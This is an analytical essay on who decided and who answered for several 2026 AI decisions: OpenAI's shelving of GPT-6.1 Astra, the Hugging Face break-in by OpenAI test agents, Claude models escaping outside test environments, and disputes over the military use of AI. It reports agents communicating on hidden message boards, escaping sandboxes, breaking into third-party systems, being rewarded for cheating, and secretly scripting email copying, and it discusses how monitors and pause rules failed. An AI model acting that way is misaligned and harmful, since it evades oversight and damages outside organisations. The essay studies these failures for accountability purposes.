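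The shelving also fits the promise that followed the GPT-4o update. In May 2025 OpenAI admitted that it had used tests for deception more to track its progress than to block launches, and said that this would change. Sixteen months later, deception was among its reasons for cancelling one. The promise may have helped, but OpenAI had other reasons to be careful by then. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had paused much of the work on its most capable models a few days before the announcement. (The model that caused the pause was a different one, according to Mint.)

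It isn't clear who made the decision. Jain explained it in public, but the reports say only that "OpenAI" shelved the model after researchers flagged its behaviour. Under the company's published rules, the chief executive or his designee makes the final decision on severe risks, but nobody has said whether the company used that procedure here. Altman may have followed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, Jain may have had the authority herself, or the product managers may have agreed to drop the model without being overruled.

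This affects how much other companies can learn from the case. If a product head wanted to launch and safety staff stopped him, their test results had a real influence on the decision. But customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so the product head may have had commercial reasons to hold the model back too. The delay also cost less than it might have, because OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and safety staff distrusted, as HH was.

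OpenAI has not said how much worse the model did, or whether it set the passing score before it saw the results. Setting the score in advance would protect Jain's staff from pressure to lower it for a model that nearly passed. Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models it releases to users. That does not settle whether OpenAI's employees could keep using this one, which would be a separate release decision with its own risks.

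### Missing cases and hindsight

Free Press Journal calls the shelving a rare case of a major developer holding back a model for safety reasons. Such cases may only seem rare because the public seldom hears about them. A quiet delay causes no user anger or lawsuit that would draw attention to it, and the company may not want competitors to know.

Suppose safety staff object to 20 launches, and executives accept 15 of the objections and reject five. Two of the five products then cause scandals, and the press reports both. The press also reports one of the 15 launches that executives stopped or changed. Readers will know of three cases, and in two of them executives rejected the objection, although they rejected only a quarter of all the objections. Cases like HH and Meta's chatbots are therefore a poor basis for estimating how often companies overrule their staff, though this does not excuse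 what happened in either case.

Lawsuits sometimes reveal decisions that companies made privately. During the New Mexico trial, Axios published *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026). If Meta held the product back because of those tests, its testers did their job well, but the headline would still make the company look bad.

The people who choose which documents to publish usually want to prove something. Lawyers trying to win a case selected the documents in the New Mexico filing, and Meta has an equally obvious interest in saying that the selection misleads. OpenAI wrote its own account of the GPT-4o update within a week of withdrawing it. Some employees who spoke to the New York Times had the company's permission, while others stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs. Readers can most trust the facts that both sides accept. OpenAI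 and its anonymous employees agree that testers had doubts and that the company released the model because users liked it. Meta and the attorney general agree that the standards were genuine and that safety staff wrote the objections.

Written records also favour people who write things down. Sinha's objection survives because he put it in a message, while the views of an executive who speaks only in meetings survive only in other people's summaries. After the New Mexico case, employees at other companies may raise their concerns in person instead. That would protect their employers from embarrassment but make it harder for the employees to prove later that they had objected.

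Warnings also seem clearer in hindsight. A December 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times claimed that OpenAI's "own safety team had pointed out risks" before the GPT-4o update, and that a "30-year-old marketeer" with the final say had overruled it. According to earlier accounts, the doubts came from the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone, and some of its members said only that the model felt off. Turley's background was in product development, not marketing, and no one has confirmed that he had the final say. The commentary may be right that OpenAI should have waited, but it makes the choice look much easier than it was.

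To judge such a warning fairly, executives need to know how often the same people gave similar warnings about products that turned out well. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The testers' unease about HH was much more informative if HH was the only update that worried them than if all five did, but OpenAI's account doesn't specify which was the case. This is much less of a problem for Sinha's warning, because he objected to a specific feature for a specific reason that people could understand without seeing the results.

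### The three decisions compared

OpenAI's testers warned about HH but could not say precisely what was wrong with it, so better tests were a sensible remedy. Meta's safety staff identified the problem precisely but lost the argument, so better tests would have helped them little without more authority. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had measured a fault and someone there was willing to act on it, though outsiders cannot tell who.

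| | GPT-4o update, 2025 | Meta's chatbot standards | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | ChatGPT's product team, under Nick Turley, which tracked how many users came back | Mark Zuckerberg, according to a meeting summary and employees' messages | Unknown; the aim was a model that needed less human help |
| What staff knew | Some testers thought the model felt off, but had no test for flattery | Safety staff had objected in writing to romantic chatbots involving minors | Tests had found more deception than in the previous model, and actions beyond its authority |
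| Who approved | OpenAI, which has not named the person | Legal, public policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist approved the standards; employees attributed the refusal of parental controls to Zuckerberg | Nobody approved the release, and it is unclear who stopped it |
| Who answered afterwards | The company, in two published explanations | A spokesman, and then the company in court | Saachi Jain, in a newspaper interview |
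| Result | OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout | Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them | OpenAI cancelled the October release |

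## Investigations of the 2026 agent incidents

The flattering ChatGPT update, Meta's chatbots and GPT-6.1 Astra were all meant for the public, so somebody had to decide whether to launch them. The most serious known AI incident of 2026 mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release. In July, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) left the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this, but some OpenAI employees had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

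### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work separately and without internet access. In May, during training, they began leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service, and some got online. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, shows roughly who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | Who had the information | Could they stop the work? | What happened |
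|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | Unknown | The activity continued |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced an alert to agents in a hacking test | They advised on it; who would have decided is unclear | They advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders found that agents had taken control of the shared service | They could take the service offline | They rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July |
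| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in but did not know who was behind it | Hugging Face could protect only its own systems | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's responders traced a new alert to the agents, and then connected them to Hugging Face | Yes | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

In their summary of a UN panel's findings, Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

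The on-call staff knew about the messages on 27 June, and at least two groups of employees had seen them by 5 July. OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or the significance of the agents' communication.

The decision on 27 June may have been easier to defend at the time than it is now. The agents were taking a hacking test, so an alert about suspicious behaviour could have looked like a sign that the test was working. To see the problem, the on-call staff needed to know what the test allowed, and perhaps what another team had seen in May. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone had told them.

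OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that differ slightly on how much the company should have done. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) it writes that they "should have". OpenAI admits only in the second account that someone had a duty to act, and neither account identifies that person.

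### Why the tests restarted

The responders who rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July closed the route the agents had used to take control of it, and in doing so wiped the agents' messages. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents had got online again and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

The responders had treated the event as a security problem, and a security engineer could repair the service without asking why the model had attacked it. But the repair could not remove habits the model had already learned. OpenAI later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, and that the main model had been in training while the earlier message board existed. A researcher who knew about the activity in May might have warned that the model would look for another way out.

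OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it at first understood even the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security issue. It now attributes the break-in to misalignment, meaning that the models pursued something the company did not intend. OpenAI admits in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents. If security staff are responsible for break-ins and alignment researchers for models' motives, a model that breaks into systems for a bad reason can end up being neither group's responsibility.

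The restart was probably the best chance to prevent the attack, because OpenAI had already stopped the tests and someone had to let them continue. That person needed to know that the old route was closed, and also that the agents had been cooperating and were likely to try again. OpenAI doesn't name the person who approved the restart. Someone better informed might have approved it anyway, since the agents then escaped through a software flaw that was unknown to OpenAI.

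Each company also knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not that they had reached Hugging Face. The companies did not realise that they might be investigating the same event until 20 July, when their staff compared findings.

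Even then, the shutdown took nine days. OpenAI halted the hacking tests on 20 July and all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had missed. Someone with the authority to stop a model also needs a complete list of where it is running.

### What outsiders could examine

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but there was so much material that the researchers had to rely heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable.

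METR's investigation provides little evidence about who knew of the warnings and who decided to continue. Its agreed scope began on 26 June, so it excluded what the internal team saw in May, and the researchers looked almost entirely at records from 7 July onwards. The scope also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI for an account of these decisions and who knew what.

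OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that no removal mattered to its conclusions except where it says so. It took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the work. It also admits that the wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial decisions, while standing by its conclusions. (Tomek Korbak, METR's main technical contact at OpenAI, was one of the three researchers the company later dismissed.)

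The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed on 21 September with a brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It draws on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, so it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's timeline. Its main contribution on responsibility is the point that AI failures cross company and national borders, and that no single organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The panel reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity but leaves recommendations to others.

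METR has since called for fuller investigations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned changes would address the causes. Investigators should also interview the on-call staff and whoever approved the restart, because finding out why a model tried to escape may not explain why the people who saw it trying did not stop it.

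### Outside test environments

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of its own tests. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and entered real organisations' systems without permission. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the tests were misconfigured and the incidents dated back to April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months.

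Nobody could have found the incidents by reading the records manually. An employee who read 100 records a day would have needed almost four years to finish, and would have found about one incident for every 35,000 records. Anthropic needed automated monitoring, but Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the company told the public its models had been running without the monitoring it uses on released versions. There is a reason to turn off some safeguards, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to hack, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring.

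A contractor who runs a test usually knows more about the test environment, while the developer knows more about the model. Suppose a contractor builds an environment that safely contained last year's models, and a developer then sends it a model that is much better at hacking. The contractor may assume that the developer has told it everything it needs to know, and the developer may assume that the contractor has checked the environment's security. Both can do their usual jobs without anyone checking whether the environment can contain the new model.

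Calling such a test misconfigured identifies the fault but not who should have found it. A contract could assign that responsibility by naming one person on each side who must confirm that the test is isolated before a run, and by giving both of them the power to stop the run. The developer would still be responsible for deciding to run its model without monitoring, because a contractor may be unable to know what the developer normally monitors.

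Meta and Google also had incidents during outside evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Meta, like Anthropic, disclosed its case in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. One company's disclosure may therefore have led others to look for problems they had missed or admit ones they already knew about.

Companies that supplied services to the victims also had to explain their part. OpenAI's agents had used a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief told Reuters that the customer had left the system open to anyone on the internet and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's report gives the same account. The statement is a fair defence of Modal, but it places the problem with the next party in the chain, as the engineers Widder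 and Nafus interviewed did.

### Telling the people affected

In June, OpenAI's agents entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, and admitted in October that its response was "not good enough".

There were two delays with different explanations. Between June and August, OpenAI may not have known, a problem better monitoring could fix. After that, somebody at the company knew, but OpenAI had not told the government. This second delay lasted between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. By contrast, it told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

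OpenAI's technical report offers a possible reason for the delay. In late August the company promised to clarify who makes several decisions after an incident, including how to notify those affected. It was therefore still working out who should decide when to tell a victim in the same month that it learned about the Medicare portal. Staff may also have wanted to confirm the facts first, which would justify some delay. But an organisation that hasn't noticed an intrusion cannot protect itself while it waits for a full explanation, and a company can warn it early while making clear that the facts are uncertain.

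cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* argues that the break-in at Hugging Face probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If so, a developer could have to report a minor accident with a released model but not a serious attack by one it was still testing. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants companies to be required to publish records of what their engineers asked agents to do and what the agents did. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* suggests that Article 55 of the Act already requires part of this disclosure.

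Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other U.S. states asked it to preserve documents. These documents could eventually show who received the warnings, which neither METR nor the UN panel was able to establish.

OpenAI has become more open since then. In September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour and announced a new system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. On 18 November it disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but had never run them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that this had happened only a few weeks earlier. It is easier to disclose an event that harmed nobody, so how OpenAI handles the next intrusion into someone else's systems will be a better test of its openness.

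### Pauses and new duties

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports, and restarted the run on 28 August. OpenAI took both steps in response to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence about Astra's hacking abilities. The 11-day halt in September followed another escape.

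OpenAI lost time and money to these pauses, which show that it can stop important work. But it attributes them to the company without saying who ordered them or whether anyone objected. Both pauses came after models had escaped. In June, the question was whether a much smaller group of employees could stop one test before it did any harm.

OpenAI's new rules deal with that question more directly.

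| Change | Who has to act | Does OpenAI name an owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Aim to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity | Automated monitors, which notify security and research staff | No |
| Pause the activity unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Safety, security and research teams | No, the duty belongs to three teams |
| Allow staff to end an experiment after a severe alert | Whoever receives the alert | No, but the person on call has the power |
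| Set clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run | OpenAI promised these in August | No |
| Shut down a test automatically if staff do not respond | A system that OpenAI was still building in August | No |

The duty to pause is the most important change. On-call staff now need a reason to let a test continue, whereas in June they apparently needed one to stop it. If the monitors meet their target and nobody can explain a severe alert, the activity should stop within an hour. After the alert on 27 June, the agents' activity continued for about a week, until it took down the shared service.

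OpenAI's published rule doesn't settle whether any one of the three teams sharing the duty may pause the work or all three must agree first. If one team is enough, a single worried employee can stop the work and the other teams cannot block the pause. If all three must agree, each may wait for the others while the 30 minutes run out. The automatic shutdown would avoid this problem because the work would stop if everyone waited, although somebody would still have to choose which alerts trigger it.

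The rule also depends on what counts as severe. The staff who decided on 27 June that the test could continue might also have classed the alert as minor. OpenAI has promised to define which behaviour requires escalation, and the definition will help most if researchers and security staff write it together. A named person should then review the alerts that staff dismissed, because the test continues after a mistaken dismissal and nothing draws attention to the mistake.

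### Better engineering or clearer ownership

The incidents may have been mainly technical failures that no change in job descriptions would have prevented. The UN panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, gives neglected basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson and training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals as the more serious concern.

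OpenAI's findings support this reading. The agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, so an owner could not have ordered anyone to repair them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, but those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that had learned to give up on a broken task might never have looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

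OpenAI's strongest technical claim is that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved those monitors after studying how the agents had behaved, so that result partly reflects hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff received one and let the test continue.

The two kinds of remedy work together, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose monitors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting an escape in time, and staff have a 40 per cent chance of stopping the work once alerted.

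| Remedy | Chance of an alert | Chance that staff then stop the work | Chance of preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Better monitors | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Clearer ownership | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Both | 95% | 80% | 76% |

Either remedy alone would still fail more often than it succeeded. The real figures are unknown, and training that made escapes rarer would reduce the need for both. But a company with excellent monitors gains more from deciding who must respond to them than a company with poor ones, because that person will have more alerts to act on.

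Some people take the technical reading too far and treat the agents as responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents' message boards as several AI "civilizations", and that critics replied that this drew attention away from OpenAI's lax security and monitoring. Patel's description resembles the habit of blaming the computer that Nissenbaum described in 1996. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents were serving an assigned goal, so whoever set the goal and the conditions of the work is accountable. That is too simple if it means one person, because different people may have chosen the test, trained the model and turned off its safeguards.

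Clearer ownership would probably have made little difference in May, when the people who saw the activity may not have realised that it mattered. It would not have corrected OpenAI's underestimate of the model either, since a named owner who also underestimated it would have left it unmonitored too. It could have made much more difference on 27 June and 7 July. By then several people at the company had the information, and one person with a duty to collect it before the tests continued could have asked them.

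## Disputes over what the technology is used for

OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into Hugging Face, so nobody had to defend the break-in as a goal afterwards. In military work, officials usually have a specific use in mind, and the specialists who build the technology have taken different positions on whether they should have a say in it.

### Two groups of physicists in June 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the US government on atomic policy, concluded that the country should use the atomic bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. When the physicist Arthur Compton told his colleagues in Chicago about this conclusion, some of them formed a committee led by James Franck, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). They finished their report ten days later.

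In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote as "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger" that other people did not know about, without claiming any authority over national policy. Because they understood the physics, they knew that other countries could build atomic bombs within a few years. They argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island.

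Compton also sat on the government's Scientific Panel with Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. On 16 June the panel reached the opposite conclusion in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), saying it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Yet it ended the two-page memorandum by stating that scientists had "no claim to special competence in solving the political, social, and military problems" of atomic power.

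The government had asked for their opinion, so they were entitled to give it, and in the disclaimer they told officials not to treat it as expert knowledge. But one of their reasons, that they could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war, looked more technical than it was. Physicists could predict how bright an explosion would look from ten miles away, but not whether it would persuade Japan's government to surrender.

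Both groups left the final decision to the government. They disagreed about the bomb and about what scientists should do when they have important knowledge but no authority. Franck's group volunteered a warning about politics, while the panel answered the question it was asked and then played down its right to answer it.

On 21 June the Interim Committee sided with the panel, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb's development. The panel had also recommended telling Britain, Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it, but the committee decided only that President Truman should mention a new kind of weapon when he went to Berlin in July. Officials followed the physicists' advice where it matched what they had decided on 1 June and weakened it where it did not, so it is hard to tell whether the panel influenced them at all.

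### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify vehicles, people and other objects in drone video. Google had a contract to help. In the spring of 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They wrote that the company "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen employees resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use.

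In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the Maven contract when it expired in 2019. Instead of accepting the policy they had asked for, Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, other technology whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The principles arguably allowed another contract like Maven. A program that finds lorries in drone footage can help someone bomb them, but its supplier can say that its main purpose is to find lorries.

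The signatories were only about 5 per cent of Google's roughly 85,000 employees, so a small minority can change a company's decision. But the Maven contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, and Google's parent company had revenue of more than $110 billion the year before. Executives might have resisted much harder if they had needed the contract. The Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, including Palantir.

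In February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Executives may reasonably change a policy when they think the world has become more dangerous. But the employees of 2018 had won only a promise, which Google kept until it changed its mind.

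### Anthropic's two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for military users always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

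Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that the limits were based on the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail. This is a strong argument about weapons. Suppose a program that identifies military vehicles is right 99 per cent of the time, and 100 of the 100,000 vehicles in an area are military. It will correctly identify 99 of them but mistake 999 civilian vehicles for military ones, so about 91 per cent of its targets will be civilian. An engineer can calculate that figure, although she can't measure how many mistaken attacks a war would justify.

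Anthropic's argument about surveillance was only partly technical. It worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a technical fault. But it also believed that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Testing a model cannot show that the government should refrain from something the law allows, so on this second point Anthropic was claiming a narrow say in what the technology was used for.

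On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Amodei three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth threatened either to label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

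Amodei refused on 26 February in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The next day, Anthropic had only hours left to accept what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, Nolan reported in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’* (2026). Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in March the department formally applied the label, which it had traditionally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

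### OpenAI's agreement

That same evening, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for the department's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the department agreed with OpenAI's principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. But the agreement allowed all lawful uses and relied largely on existing law and department policy for its limits. Altman later admitted the hurried deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy, and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

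CNBC reported that Altman told staff at an early March meeting that they did not get to make operational decisions. They might approve of one military action and disapprove of another, he said, but they would have no say in either. He added that the department wanted OpenAI's technical advice and would let the company build the safeguards it thought appropriate.

| Person | Who should decide on use |
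|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The department makes military decisions, but Anthropic may rule out two broad kinds of use in advance |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The military makes operational decisions, and OpenAI chooses its own technical safeguards |
| Pete Hegseth, Department of Defense | The department may use a product in any lawful way, and no supplier may have a veto |
| Donald Trump | The commander-in-chief and the leaders he appoints decide how the military fights |

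Altman and Amodei disagreed less than one might expect of rivals. Like Altman, Amodei accepted that operational decisions belonged to the military, and he maintained that his exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

OpenAI claimed less authority than Anthropic but may have kept more practical control. Anthropic restricted military users only by contract, and it had no way to see how the department used Claude or technical means to block a forbidden use. OpenAI had safeguards that could make a model refuse a request. If those safeguards ever blocked a lawful order, the department could complain about OpenAI much as it did about Anthropic.

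Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed an open letter urging their leaders to stand together and refuse what the Department of War had demanded of Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics hardware, resigned in March. She thought surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. On 13 March a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They signed in their personal capacities, so the brief did not commit their employers.

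### Two rulings on two labels

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August 2026. She found that officials had illegally punished it for criticising the government and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can inspect. But Lin noted that nobody disputed the department's right to choose another supplier.

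On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the other label. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company might design the model to refuse work the department considered necessary.

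The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But every AI developer trains its models, and nearly all send updates. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government could answer that Anthropic, unlike most contractors, had refused some uses.

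The rulings concern what officials may do to a company after it refuses their terms. Neither court ruled that Anthropic must sell Claude without limits or that the department must accept limits.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026, so the label upheld in September still stands. The label lets the department bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but does not apply to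 the rest of the government.

Emil Michael, the department's head of research, defended the label on CNBC on 20 November. He said that Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude to develop weapons or manage battles, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These restrictions are a good reason for a missile manufacturer to choose another model, but they hardly explain why a contractor should not use Claude to schedule uniform deliveries.

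### An engineer who refuses

These disputes involve three separate claims: that an engineer may refuse to take part, that a company may restrict its customers, and that an elected government should have the last word. Someone can accept any of these claims and doubt the others, but people on both sides often treat them as one.

The case for an engineer's right to refuse is that building a weapon is her own act, even if someone else ordered it. Democracies have excused conscientious objectors from compulsory military service even in major wars. An engineer who never enlisted has at least as good a claim to be excused, and the government can still look for someone else to do the work.

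Her employer can reply that she knew about its customers when she took the job. That may justify moving her to another project, or even letting her go if there is no other work, but it does not oblige her to continue. The employer has a better objection when she tries to decide for her colleagues. The Google employees who resigned over Maven only refused to take part themselves. Those who asked for a permanent ban on warfare technology wanted to stop other engineers from doing work that some of those engineers may have thought honourable. They were entitled to ask, but they needed to give the company reasons to adopt their view beyond their own right of conscience.

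General-purpose models make the right to refuse less useful. An engineer on Maven could decline to improve a program that analysed drone footage. An engineer who helps train Claude or ChatGPT to write essays has no military task to decline, even though the company may later sell the same model to the military. She can avoid contributing only by leaving the company.

### A company that restricts its customers

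Sellers routinely attach conditions to what they sell, and AI developers often know better than their customers where a product will fail. A developer that states its conditions before signing a contract deceives nobody, and a customer who dislikes those conditions can buy elsewhere. A company's refusal matters more than one employee's, because the company can withhold the whole product.

Companies have less right to impose limits when a customer has no real alternative. If only one developer could provide a capability the military needed, its terms of use would work like a law nobody had voted for. In February Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, which weakens this objection to Anthropic's limits. But he also described Claude's abilities as "exquisite", and CNBC reported that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks failed, so replacing it may not have been easy.

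A limit on a broad kind of use can also involve the company in particular operations. Suppose 200 drones attack a base, and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot. Approving them all would take more than half an hour, so the commander wants the defences to fire on their own. A ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not cover this, because the drones have no crew, but one of them could be flying close to a piloted aircraft, and firing at it could kill the pilot. If the commander has to ask the company what its contract means, the company takes part in an operational decision. If she interprets the contract herself, the limit depends on her good faith. The company and the department could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing on examples in advance, but they wouldn't think of every case.

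### A government with the last word

The argument for government authority rests partly on elections, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei or Altman. It also rests on the practical concern that a commander cannot rely on software that might refuse an order. The America First Policy Institute argued in a brief supporting the government that a supplier who can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage.

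People who admire Anthropic's limits might hate those set by another supplier. A company with different politics might, for example, forbid the military to use its models to defend a particular ally. If a supplier may overrule elected officials on surveillance on moral grounds, it is hard to explain why it may not do the same on alliances.

But an elected government's final authority over what the military does does not give it a right to any company's help on any terms. The government can decide to build an autonomous weapon without making a particular developer supply the software. Winning an election also does not entitle officials to punish a company for criticising them.

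The department's formula of "all lawful uses" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. The department's own lawyers often decide first, sometimes about programmes kept secret from voters. Weber excused officials for carrying out orders they disliked on the grounds that their leader took personal responsibility, but voters can't hold a leader responsible for a use they don't know about. The argument from elections would support a public law better than a private contract. Congress could debate whether the government may use AI to combine Americans' records on a large scale, and then permit or forbid it for every supplier.

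### Where the claims conflict

All three claims can hold at once as long as the government has another willing supplier. An engineer can decline, her company can keep its terms, and the government can still carry out its policy. Whether refusals amount to a veto therefore depends partly on how many suppliers there are. If eight companies each independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing a use, the chance that all would refuse would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. With two companies, it would be 25 per cent.

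The companies might coordinate their decisions. The open letter from OpenAI and Google employees asked their leaders to stand together, and if every capable developer had refused, the department could not have used their models as it wished. Even if the signatories were right about the use, a joint refusal that leaves the government without a supplier needs a stronger justification than one person's refusal, because it comes much closer to making policy.

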